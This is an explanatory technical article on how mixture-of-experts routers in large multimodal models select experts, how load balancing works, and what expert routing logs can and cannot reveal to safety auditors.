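# Mixture-of-experts routing in large multimodal models, and what expert specialisation does to safety analysis

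## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and why are many large multimodal models built this way?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network with many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small learned router that selects a few of them to process each piece of input. Because only the selected experts run, developers can enlarge the model without a matching increase in the computation needed to run it. Most of the leading open models of 2026 have this design, including many multimodal ones, which take in images (and sometimes video or audio) as well as text. The design also interests safety researchers because the router's selections record which parts of the model ran.

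### Inside a layer

Nearly all of these models are Transformers, which process tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, or a patch of an image. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers.

Each layer first applies attention, which mixes information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to earlier in the sentence. Then a feed-forward network, a few large matrices with a simple nonlinear function in between, processes each token separately. Each step adds an update to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and a step that contributes nothing leaves it unchanged.

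A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention step and swaps the single feed-forward network for many. If *x* is a token's vector after attention, an ordinary layer outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F* is the feed-forward network. The new layer outputs

*x* + *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + …

where the sum runs only over the experts *E* that the router selected, and each *g* is a weight that the router assigns. The experts have the same shape and different contents. Some models add a shared expert, which runs for every token whatever the router decides. The set of experts selected for a token, in one layer or across all of them, is its route.

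### How a picture becomes tokens

Text splits easily into tokens, but an image first has to be cut into pieces. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14. One matrix multiplication then turns each patch's pixel values into a vector the same length as a text token's. They call this approach early fusion, because one Transformer handles both kinds of token from its first layer, with almost no parameters reserved for images. In late fusion, a separate network called the vision encoder processes the image first and passes its output to a language model. Across 457 trained models, Shukor and colleagues found no inherent advantage for late fusion, and a slight advantage for early fusion at small computing budgets.

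Qwen3-VL, one of the models that researchers have examined most closely, uses late fusion. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), from Alibaba's model team, describes three parts: a vision encoder, a small merger network that compresses each 2-by-2 block of visual features into one token, and a language model. The language model comes from the Qwen3 series, which was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text, according to the earlier *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025). To add vision, the team first trained the merger alone on 67 billion tokens, then trained all three parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more. The experts and routers of Qwen3-VL therefore developed on text before they were trained on images.

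Developers use labels such as "natively multimodal" loosely. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) applies the term to the whole Gemma 4 family, but most of the models have a vision encoder whose weights stay frozen throughout pre-training. The exception, a 12-billion-parameter model without experts, replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder with a single 35-million-parameter matrix.

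An image can take up many tokens. In *Lit Up but Not Needed*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three multimodal mixture-of-experts models with up to 1,280 tokens per image in Qwen3-VL, 1,024 in Kimi-VL (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and 280 in Gemma 4. In their test prompts for Qwen3-VL, image tokens outnumbered text tokens 18 to 1, so the router handled mostly image tokens.

### What is stored and what runs

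A model's total parameters are all its learned numbers, and its active parameters are the ones used to process a single token. In a dense model, which has no experts, the two counts are practically the same, so adding capacity increases the computation needed for every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this increase because developers can add experts while keeping the number that run for each token fixed.

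In the name Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, "30B" means about 30 billion parameters in total and "A3B" means about 3 billion active. According to Qwen, the language model has 48 layers, each with 128 experts, and each layer runs 8 of them per token. There is no shared expert. A token therefore passes through 48 × 8 = 384 of the 48 × 128 = 6,144 experts, or one in sixteen.

*An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists token vectors of 2,048 numbers and experts with an inner width of 768 for the text version of the model. Each expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 768, or 4.72 million parameters. All 6,144 experts together hold 29.0 billion parameters, and the 384 that run for one token hold 1.8 billion. Attention, the vocabulary tables and the routers add about 1.5 billion, all of which are used for every token. Excluding the vision encoder, the model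 therefore has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token. These totals match the figures in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

Experts contain 95% of this language model's parameters, but only a little over half of the parameters active for a given token. The other active parameters are outside the experts, where there are no routing decisions to record.

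Shukor and colleagues use a standard estimate of training compute, about six operations per active parameter per token. By that estimate, training on a 1,280-token image takes about 25 trillion operations in a model with 3.3 billion active parameters, compared with about 234 trillion in a dense model with 30.5 billion parameters. Using about a ninth of the compute per token matters a lot in multimodal models because one image can add more tokens than a page of text.

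Mixture-of-experts models still need a lot of memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token and so all of them normally have to stay loaded. According to Google DeepMind, the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 takes up 52 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with 64 for the dense 31-billion-parameter version and 24 for the dense 12-billion-parameter version.

### Do the idle experts earn their place?

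Multimodal models mostly do benefit from a mixture-of-experts design, though the size of the benefit depends on the comparison. Shukor and colleagues trained early-fusion models with eight experts per layer, one of them active per token, and compared them with dense models that had the same number of active parameters. The mixtures reached a lower prediction error, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and the largest mixtures had only 3.4 billion active parameters. The researchers tried only one arrangement of experts, much coarser than those in current products.

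Qwen reports that its larger, text-only mixtures of experts performed about as well as dense models with five times as many active parameters, trained on the same data. Gemma 4 allows a rougher comparison that includes images. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about pictures and diagrams, the mixture with 3.8 billion active parameters scored 73.8. The dense 31-billion version scored only slightly higher, 76.9, with eight times as many active parameters, and the dense 12-billion version scored 69.1. On a test of retrieving details from very long texts, the mixture scored 44.1, far below the 31-billion version's 66.4 and barely above the 12-billion version's 43.4. A mixture's ability therefore lies between that of a dense model with its active parameter count and one with its total count, and where it lies varies from task to task.

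Developers of multimodal models have a second reason to use experts, besides cost. Images and text have different statistics, and a network that uses all its weights for both may handle each less well. With experts, training can divide the work among different sets of weights. Shukor and colleagues found that some experts came to process mainly one kind of input, though no rule assigned them to it.

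### From 1991 to Kimi K3

*Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea, which predates the Transformer, to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs and colleagues. In those systems every expert ran on every input, and a gating network weighted their answers. Training gave more weight to whichever expert did best on an input and adjusted that expert the most, so small initial differences grew into specialities. Even then, the experts did not always divide the work neatly. In 1992, Hampshire and Waibel described a speech recogniser with six experts and six speakers. Five speakers ended up with an expert each, and a blend of three of those experts handled the sixth.

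In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google ran only the few highest-scoring experts for each input, which lets a model's capacity grow without a matching rise in computation. The Switch Transformer, also from Google, then used sparse experts in large Transformers, sending each token to one expert. LIMoE, a 2022 Google model that learned to match pictures with captions, was the first large multimodal mixture-of-experts model. Since then, models have tended to use more and smaller experts.

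The design now dominates among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Google DeepMind's report lists twelve open-weight models near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on blind human comparisons of text answers, as of June 2026. Eleven are mixtures of experts, and the exception is Google's Gemma 4 31B. Zheng and colleagues list many multimodal models that use the design, including Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 4, GLM-4.6V, ERNIE 5.0 and Mistral Large 3. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model brand, announced *Kimi K3* as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Kimi's model card, 104 billion of these are active, and a vision encoder with 401 million parameters processes images.

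The table shows the layouts of several of these models. The figures for the first three rows come from Ge and colleagues, those for Qwen3.5 from *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), and those for Kimi K3 from its model card. The last column excludes shared experts.

| Model | Layers with experts | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Experts in the whole model |
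|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 26 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 1,664 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 1 | 3,840 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 6,144 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 10,240 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 82,432 |

Much less is public about closed models. Google stated in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 models are sparse mixtures of experts. For the earlier Gemini 1.5, Zheng and colleagues note that the organisation of the experts remains undisclosed. Google DeepMind's leaderboard leaves the type and size of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blank. OpenAI has published the layout of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight text model with 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, but this doesn't show how its closed models are designed. Research on experts in multimodal models therefore relies mainly on open-weight models, mostly the three small ones at the top of the table. Kimi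 K3 has more than thirteen times as many experts as the largest of these, so the findings may not all carry over to it.

### Why the structure matters for safety

An audit is a systematic examination of a model, by its developer or an outsider, to establish how it behaves and why. Auditors often measure behaviour with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, and the false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. Explaining the behaviour requires attribution, which means identifying the internal parts that caused a given output.

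It is hard to attribute a dense model's behaviour to particular parameters, because practically all of them run for every token. A mixture-of-experts model looks more promising, because anyone who runs it can log every expert its routers select. Qwen3-VL's routers make 491,520 selections when it reads one image of 1,280 tokens. If a handful of experts handled dangerous requests, an auditor could hope to find them in that log, monitor them, and check whether safety training had changed them.

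Routing logs also have limits. Eight experts out of 128 can combine in about 1.4 trillion ways in a single layer, so a log does not give a short list of experts to investigate. An expert that runs also may not matter. Ge and colleagues identified 727 experts in Qwen3-VL that worked almost exclusively on image tokens and received a quarter of all image-token selections. Removing all 727 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average across their tests of visual perception. The log was accurate but a poor guide to which experts the model needed for those tests. It is therefore unclear whether dividing a model into experts makes it easier or harder to examine.

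## How does the router choose which experts process a token?

The router scores every expert in its layer for each token, runs the few experts with the highest scores, and blends their outputs in proportion to those scores. The scoring takes one matrix multiplication. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the matrix has 128 rows of 2,048 numbers, one row per expert. The model's 48 routers hold about 12.6 million parameters in total, or 0.04% of the language model's parameters.

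### One token, four experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set out the computation that most recent models share. After attention, the layer rescales the token's vector to a standard size. The result is the hidden state *h*. The router multiplies *h* by its matrix *W*, which gives one number per expert:

*r* = *Wh*

These numbers are the router logits. Each one is the dot product of *h* with one expert's row of *W*, so it is high when the two vectors point in similar directions.

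Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two per token (*k* = 2), and the logits for a token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, and divides each result by their sum, 12.12. The router then keeps the two highest values and divides them by their sum, 0.83, so that they again add up to one.

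| Expert | Logit | Softmax over all four | Selected | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.61 | yes | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.22 | yes | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | no | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | no | 0 |

For an expert *i* in the selected set *S*, the whole procedure comes down to

*g*ᵢ = exp(*r*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*r*ⱼ), where the sum runs over the experts *j* in *S*.

For this token, the layer skips experts 3 and 4, runs experts 1 and 2 on *h*, and computes *y* = 0.73 *E*₁(*h*) + 0.27 *E*₂(*h*). It adds *y* to the residual stream, and the next layer takes the result as its input.

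Models differ in how they set the weights. Some skip the second division, which leaves the weights at 0.61 and 0.22 and makes the layer's update a little smaller. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation for a standard layer in this form. Other models replace softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each logit separately to a value between 0 and 1. With a sigmoid and a final division, the same two experts would get 0.55 and 0.45. A log that lists only the selected experts would be identical in all three cases.

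The router scores each token's vector, which attention has already mixed with information from earlier tokens. It receives no label for the kind of token. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same routing equations for image and text tokens, and each token gets its own selection of experts. When Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday text and into a text about programming, GPT-OSS-20B selected mostly the same experts in its first layer and increasingly different ones in later layers. Across five text models, they also found that tokens with similar vectors get similar logits, though quite different vectors can get similar logits too.

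In the two multimodal models measured in *FastMMoE* (2025), the router spread weight more evenly across the selected experts for image tokens than for text tokens. The leading expert often got more than 0.27 of the total weight for a text token, but only 0.16 to 0.19 for an image token.

### How the router learns

Training changes each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the model's error. The selection step has no useful gradient. If expert 3's logit rises from 0.50 to 0.51, experts 1 and 2 are still the top two and the output stays exactly the same.

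Several research groups treated the selection as a gambling problem, in which the router tries experts and learns from the rewards. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the simpler method that Shazeer and colleagues introduced in 2017, which is to multiply each selected expert's output by its weight. The weight varies smoothly with the logits, so it has a gradient even though the selection does not. In the example,

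∂*y*/∂*r*₁ = *g*₁*g*₂ (*E*₁(*h*) − *E*₂(*h*)),

where *g*₁*g*₂ is about 0.20. The derivative for *r*₂ is the same with the opposite sign. Training in effect compares the two outputs. If a blend closer to expert 1's output would lower the error, training raises *r*₁ and lowers *r*₂.

The derivatives for *r*₃ and *r*₄ are zero. Experts 3 and 4 also receive no gradient from this token, because they contributed nothing to the output. Expert 3 might have handled the token better than expert 2, but the model never computed expert 3's output, so training cannot compare the two.

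The formula for the weights affects the gradient the router gets. If a model skips the second division, the logits of unselected experts stay in the softmax's denominator and so get a gradient. But that gradient depends only on the outputs of experts that ran, so it carries no information about what the others would have done. If a model runs only one expert per token, the second division would always give that expert a weight of 1, and the router would get no gradient from the model's error. Models with *k* = 1 therefore have to use the raw softmax value as the weight. Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured that routing needs at least two experts per token, but research from 2021 onwards showed that one expert can work well.

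An expert that isn't selected for one token can still learn from others. Training on those tokens changes its row of *W*, which may raise its logit for the first token next time. Some models also add random noise to *h* before routing, which occasionally causes a different expert to be selected. However, *ProbMoE* (2026) argues that training explores too few of the possible combinations. Experts that the router selects more often early on get more training, which can make the router select them even more often. Developers use load balancing to limit this effect.

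### Why the output jumps when the selection changes

Suppose that *h* changes gradually, so that expert 2's logit falls and expert 3's rises until both reach 0.75, while expert 1's stays at 2.0. At that point the second place carries a weight of 0.22. Just before the tie, the weight belongs to expert 2, and just after it, to expert 3. The layer's output changes abruptly by

0.22 × (*E*₃(*h*) − *E*₂(*h*)),

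however small the final change in *h* was. If the two experts' outputs have values of 2 and −6 at some position in the vector, the number at that position drops by about 1.8. An ordinary feed-forward network has no such jumps.

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the jumps geometrically, dividing a layer's possible inputs into regions where the router selects the same set of experts. The boundaries lie where the *k*-th and the next-highest logits tie. Nearly all of the space close to a boundary is near a tie between two experts rather than three or more.

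They also prove that an input which drifts at random will eventually cross a boundary. How soon depends on its distance from the nearest one. For two experts, that distance is the gap between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their rows of *W*. In the original example, the logit gap between experts 2 and 3 is 0.5. The proof concerns one layer and an idealised kind of drift, so it doesn't establish how often real tokens lie near a boundary. However, a log that includes the logit gap shows which selections were close.

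Replacing one expert with another changes the residual stream, which changes the router logits in later layers, as *When Can Depth Replace Precision* (2026) points out. The rest of the token's route may then change as well. When two experts' logits are close, rounding errors can be enough to cause the first swap.

Designers can remove the jumps by making sure an expert's weight has shrunk to zero by the time the expert drops out. *ReMoE* (2024) does this by running every expert whose score is above zero and using the score as the expert's weight. With the logits in the example, three experts would run. Tran Huu and colleagues object that this method requires training the router from scratch, with a start-up phase that takes nearly as much compute as training a dense model. Their own method can be added to existing models. It blends in experts whose logits come close to the cut-off, and it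 improved results on language and vision tasks, but some tokens need more than *k* experts. Plain top-*k* routing remains the usual choice.

### Shared experts and smaller experts

In a model with a shared expert, the layer's output becomes

*y* = *E*ₛ(*h*) + Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*),

where *E*ₛ is the shared expert. It has no logit and does not compete for a place, and it learns from every token. The intention, according to *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), is that the shared expert picks up features common to all tokens and leaves the specialised ones to the rest. Published counts of selected experts need some care, because some papers include shared experts in *k* and others list them separately.

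The trend towards more and smaller experts also gives the router more combinations to choose from. A layer that runs two of its 16 experts per token has 120 possible selections. Splitting each expert into quarters and running eight of them keeps the parameter count and the amount of computation the same, but raises the number of selections to about 4.4 billion. The router can then combine small pieces of capacity much more flexibly. However, it tries only one combination per token during training, so it can test only a tiny fraction of them.

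### Token choice, expert choice and dropped tokens

In token-choice routing, the method described so far, each token goes to exactly *k* experts, but some experts may process nearly all the tokens and others almost none. In expert-choice routing, each expert processes a fixed number of the tokens that score highest for it. Every expert therefore processes the same number of tokens, but a token may get several experts or none.

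Expert choice gives every expert the same number of tokens, but it doesn't suit models that write text one token at a time. Each expert picks its top tokens from the whole sequence, including later tokens that are available during training but not when the model is generating an answer. Kilian and colleagues point out that the model would learn to rely on information it later lacks. With token choice, the choice of experts for a token depends only on that token's vector. Language models therefore mostly use token choice, and so do the multimodal models built on them.

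With token choice, most of a batch can select the same expert. Experts are often on different chips, and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. Some systems therefore set an expert capacity, the maximum number of tokens each expert will process per batch. With *n* tokens, *m* experts and *k* selections per token, an even share is *kn*/*m* tokens per expert. In the four-expert layer, a batch of eight tokens makes 16 selections, or four per expert. If the capacity is also four and six tokens select expert 1, it processes only four of them.

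A dropped token gets no contribution from the expert that was full. If all of its selected experts are full and the layer has no shared expert, the token's vector leaves the expert step unchanged. V-MoE, a 2021 image model from Google, ranked image patches by an importance score and dropped the lowest-ranked ones when space ran out. With a capacity limit, a token's treatment depends on which other tokens are in the batch.

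Other systems adjust the selection instead of dropping tokens. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Sun, 2025) describes how the text model DeepSeek-V3 does this. The model adds a correction to each expert's score before selecting experts, but calculates their weights from the original scores. An overused expert can therefore lose its place to one with a lower original score. To work out which experts processed a token in such a model, an auditor needs the corrections as well as the logits.

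### What an image costs

With a fixed *k* and no dropped tokens, every token runs through the same number of experts of the same size, whether it shows a face or a patch of blank sky. The router selects which parameters process the token but does not affect the amount of computation, so it can be misleading to say, as researchers often do, that a router "allocates computation".

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B might receive a photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels and a question of 20 text tokens. The vision encoder cuts the photograph into 3,072 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which the merger reduces to 768 image tokens. Each image or text token passes through 384 experts over the whole model.

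| | Tokens | Expert selections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 768 | 294,912 | 97.5% |
| Question | 20 | 7,680 | 2.5% |
| Total | 788 | 302,592 | 100% |

Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. With 3.3 billion active parameters, the language model performs about 5.1 trillion operations on the photograph and 0.13 trillion on the question, excluding the vision encoder and the comparisons between tokens in attention. The photograph accounts for nearly all of this computation because it produces more tokens, regardless of which experts the router selects.

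Google DeepMind lets users of Gemma 4 choose a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image, and recommends the larger budgets for reading small print. The largest budget requires sixteen times as much expert computation per image as the smallest.

### Letting a token use fewer experts

A few designs let the router decide how much computation each token gets. In mixture-of-depths models, which Zheng and colleagues describe, a router gives each token a single score. A fixed share of tokens, those with the highest scores, go through the layer, and the rest skip it, including its attention. Because the cut-off depends on the scores of the whole sequence, this design has the same difficulty with later tokens as expert choice.

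Kilian and colleagues avoid the difficulty with null experts, which the router can select like any others but which output zero and need no computation. All the null experts in a layer share one logit. In the four-expert example, a null logit of 0.8 changes nothing, because experts 1 and 2 both score higher. If the null logit is 1.5, a null expert takes the second place and only expert 1 runs, with a weight of 1. At 2.5, null experts take both places and no real expert runs. The number of null experts sets the average amount of computation. With as many null experts as real ones, load balancing trains the router to fill about half of all places with null experts.

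Null experts were tested in models that read images and text. Image tokens made up about three quarters of the input, and without null experts they took the same share of the experts' computation. In the most extreme version, the router assigned more than 60% of tokens to no real expert, and text received most of the computation, even though the router was given no labels identifying the image tokens.

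Moderate use of null experts worked best. Kilian and colleagues compared two models that each ran four real experts per token on average. The first always ran four, while the second had eight places per token, about half of which went to null experts. The second model scored 0.6 to 2.1 points higher in four groups of visual tests. But in smaller experiments, models with three quarters of their places assigned to null experts did worse on tests than models with no null experts, despite lower training error.

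*FastMMoE* instead leaves out the lower-weighted experts for image tokens and concludes that this barely changes the tokens' vectors. The weights alone don't explain this result, since the lower half of an image token's selected experts still holds 42% to 48% of the total weight. The result must also depend on what those experts output.

In the null-expert models, the amount of computation used on an image also depended on the task. Real experts processed patches across most of the image when the task was only to give a one-word answer. When the task was to mark out a particular object, they mainly processed the relevant regions, and most other patches went to null experts.

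## What stops the router from overusing a few experts?

Developers even out the load during training, either by adding a penalty that grows when a few experts get most of the tokens or by applying a correction that makes busy experts harder to select. Both methods largely prevent overuse, but they also affect which tokens go to which expert. The strength of this side effect depends heavily on how varied the texts are within each batch being balanced.

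### How a few experts take over

The experts that the router selects most often early in training improve fastest, so it selects them even more. The weights of the rarely selected experts stay close to their random starting values, so sending a token to one of these experts would eventually raise the model's error. Researchers call the result routing collapse.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, measured the effect of uneven expert use in a language model with 256 experts, four active per word. Without balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load and processed more than a quarter of all words. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 39.8. Balancing lowered it to about 35.7. A balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7, so uneven use had cancelled the benefit of having eight times as many experts.

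Collapse can also make the chip that holds a popular expert run out of memory. Shazeer and colleagues therefore initialised the router's matrix to zero and added random noise to the logits, so the first selections were random and roughly even. This gave the balancing method time to take effect.

### A penalty for uneven load

The standard penalty comes from Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*. Shazeer and colleagues had used two separate penalties, one for the total weight each expert received and one for its number of tokens. The newer version combines both quantities in one formula. For a layer with *m* experts, it is

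*L* = *m* × Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the experts. The first factor, *f*ᵢ, is the share of the batch's tokens that the router sent to expert *i*. The second, *P*ᵢ, is the average softmax probability that the router gave expert *i*, taken over every token in the batch, including those that went elsewhere. Training minimises the model's prediction error plus α*L*, where α is a small number that sets the strength of the penalty.

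With four experts and one selection per token, perfect balance means every *f*ᵢ and every *P*ᵢ is 0.25. The penalty is then 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If the router sends every token to expert 1 and gives that expert an average probability of 0.7, *f*₁ is 1 and the other shares are zero, so the penalty is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8.

Training can adjust *P*ᵢ because it varies smoothly with the logits, and *f*ᵢ determines how strong the adjustment is. Penalising uneven values of *f*ᵢ directly would not work, because *f*ᵢ is a count of selections and, like the selection step itself, has no useful gradient.

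In the collapsed example, suppose the router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.7 for each token and gives each of the other three experts 0.1. Leaving aside α and the division by the number of tokens, the gradient is 0.84 for expert 1's logit and −0.28 for each of the others. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it lowers expert 1's logit and raises the rest. The router becomes more likely to select the idle experts, even though the model has not computed their outputs for any of these tokens.

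Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main objective. With that value, typically less than 1% of tokens were dropped because an expert was full. In models that run several experts per token, developers divide *f*ᵢ by *k*, so that perfect balance still gives a penalty of 1.

The penalty does not depend on what the tokens contain, so it can conflict with the task. Suppose 60 tokens in a batch of 100 come from similar lines of computer code, and expert 1 handles all 60 best. Its even share is 25. Keeping all 60 with expert 1 would reduce prediction error, but the penalty lowers expert 1's logit for each of them. The tokens whose logits for expert 1 and another expert are closest switch first. Similar tokens then go to different experts, which have to learn the same material.

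Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) call the resulting updates interference gradients in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. When they varied α in a text model with a billion parameters, small values left the load badly uneven, while large values kept it even but noticeably worsened the model's predictions.

### A correction outside the gradient

One method balances the load across experts without adding a penalty to the training loss. It gives each expert a bias, a single number that starts at zero. The router adds this bias to the expert's score when selecting experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After each batch, the method lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer. The step is the same size however large the imbalance was. Because these updates don't use the gradient,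 they don't directly pull the model's other parameters away from the task.

In the earlier four-expert example, the sigmoid scores would be 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27, and the router would select experts 1 and 2. Suppose that expert 2 is overloaded in every batch and expert 3 is underloaded. With a step of 0.001, the gap of 0.109 between them narrows by 0.002 per batch. After 55 batches, a token with these scores goes to expert 3 instead of expert 2. Expert 3's weight is then 0.41, calculated from its original score of 0.62.

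The rule adjusts the biases using the load of the previous batch, so later tokens can't affect how earlier ones are routed, as they can in expert choice. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that adjusting the biases in steps of 0.0001 balanced the load too slowly early in training, and that steps of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later on.

Tests comparing the two methods on text models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters measured how far the busiest expert exceeded its even share of tokens.

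| Model | Method | Excess load of busiest expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Penalty | 72% | 9.56 |
| 1 billion | Bias | 4% | 9.50 |
| 3 billion | Penalty | 52% | 7.97 |
| 3 billion | Bias | 4% | 7.92 |

The predictions improved only slightly, despite the much better balance. With softmax instead of sigmoid scores, the perplexities were almost identical, at 9.604 and 9.599.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company where several of these researchers worked, then used the method in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the step as 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and zero for the last 500 billion, which left the biases fixed. The team also kept a very weak penalty, with an α of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within any single text, so the model is not entirely free of balancing losses, though people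 sometimes describe it that way. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalties with biases raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5 but lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 68.3 to 67.2.

Other groups have had mixed results with biases. Sun trained two small text models with softmax scores. Biases gave a lower perplexity than the penalty with 16 experts (11.1 against 12.5) but a higher one with 64 (10.3 against 10.0). Both methods were also slow to balance the load early in training. In the 64-expert model, the busiest expert's load peaked at more than three times its even share under either method. Sun's own method solves a small assignment problem for each batch, in which no expert may exceed its share. In its best configuration, the busiest expert's load peaked at 19% above its even share, and training took 14% less time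 than with the penalty.

Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, found a clearer disadvantage for the bias method. In a text model with 10.3 billion parameters, it averaged 64.3% on seven tests, compared with 66.3% for the penalty. They also argue against aiming only for balanced traffic, because an expert can receive its full share of tokens and still handle some of them badly. Their method, which keeps the penalty and gives extra training weight to experts associated with high error, averaged 67.7%.

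### Balance across which texts?

Some of this disagreement probably comes from which tokens developers choose to average *f*ᵢ and *P*ᵢ over. A training batch for a large model contains hundreds or thousands of sequences, but each chip processes only a few of them at a time, known as a micro-batch. Common training software calculates the penalty separately for each micro-batch and averages the results, so the router has to balance the load within each micro-batch.

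A batch might consist of two micro-batches, one all code and the other all fiction, and a router with four experts might confidently split the code between experts 1 and 2 and the fiction between experts 3 and 4. Over the whole batch, every expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the penalty is 1, its value at perfect balance. But within each micro-batch, two experts get half the tokens each and two get none, so the penalty is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. The router can lower the penalty within each micro-batch only by sending code to the fiction experts and fiction to the code experts.

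Qiu, Huang and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, tested the effect of this choice on text models in *Demons in the Detail* (2025). As a fix, they had the chips share their values of *f*ᵢ, which takes only one number per expert in each layer, and calculated the penalty from the combined values. Predictions improved at all three model sizes.

| Total parameters | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity |
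|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 2 | 7.383 | 512 | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 128 | 5.779 |

In the smallest model, increasing the number of sequences from two to eight helped more than increasing the number of experts run per token from four to six, which takes far more computation. The gains from adding sequences slowed beyond 128.

Larger batches help because their texts are more varied, not because more tokens give a less noisy estimate of the load. Qiu and colleagues showed this by estimating the load from a random sample of the whole batch, with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 7.214, almost as good as with the full batch. Weakening the micro-batch penalty helped much less. In a shorter training run, it lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154 at best, while balancing over the full batch lowered it to 8.038.

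The choice also affected how much the experts specialised. With micro-batch balancing, the model selected its experts about equally often for code, mathematics and English literature. With full-batch balancing, some experts handled much more of one subject than of others. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, and these barely overlapped with the experts most used for code. Some earlier findings that experts do not specialise by subject may therefore reflect the training software more than a general property of mixtures of experts.

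Routing settles early in training, so the choice between balancing over micro-batches and over the full batch is hard to correct later. When Qiu and colleagues switched from micro-batch to full-batch balancing a tenth of the way through training, the final perplexity was 7.283, worse than the 7.199 they got with full-batch balancing from the start.

Full-batch balancing slows training because the load on the chips is less even at any given moment. Each training step took 5.8% longer for the largest model. Adding a micro-batch penalty at 1% of the main penalty's strength cut the slowdown to 2.6% and made predictions only slightly worse.

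The bias method depends on the same choice. In Qiu and colleagues' smallest model, perplexity was 8.521 when the biases followed the load of micro-batches and 8.080 when they followed the full batch. Full-batch biases did better than the micro-batch penalty (8.167) but not the full-batch penalty (8.038). DeepSeek's team found much the same in a model with a billion parameters, where the prediction error was 2.258 with a penalty on each sequence and 2.253 with either biases or a penalty on the whole batch. The original comparison by Wang, Gao and colleagues defined its penalty per sequence, so much of the apparent advantage of biases may have come from balancing over more varied text.

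Developers have not settled on one method. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey of text models, lists full-batch penalties and biases as the two usual choices for large models. Qwen3 uses the penalty and DeepSeek-V3 uses the biases. Balance in training doesn't guarantee balance in use, since users may send mostly code or mostly one language. DeepSeek therefore runs extra copies of heavily used experts on additional chips. This spreads the work without changing which experts process each token, and Li suggests that developers may come to rely on it more and balance less strictly in training.

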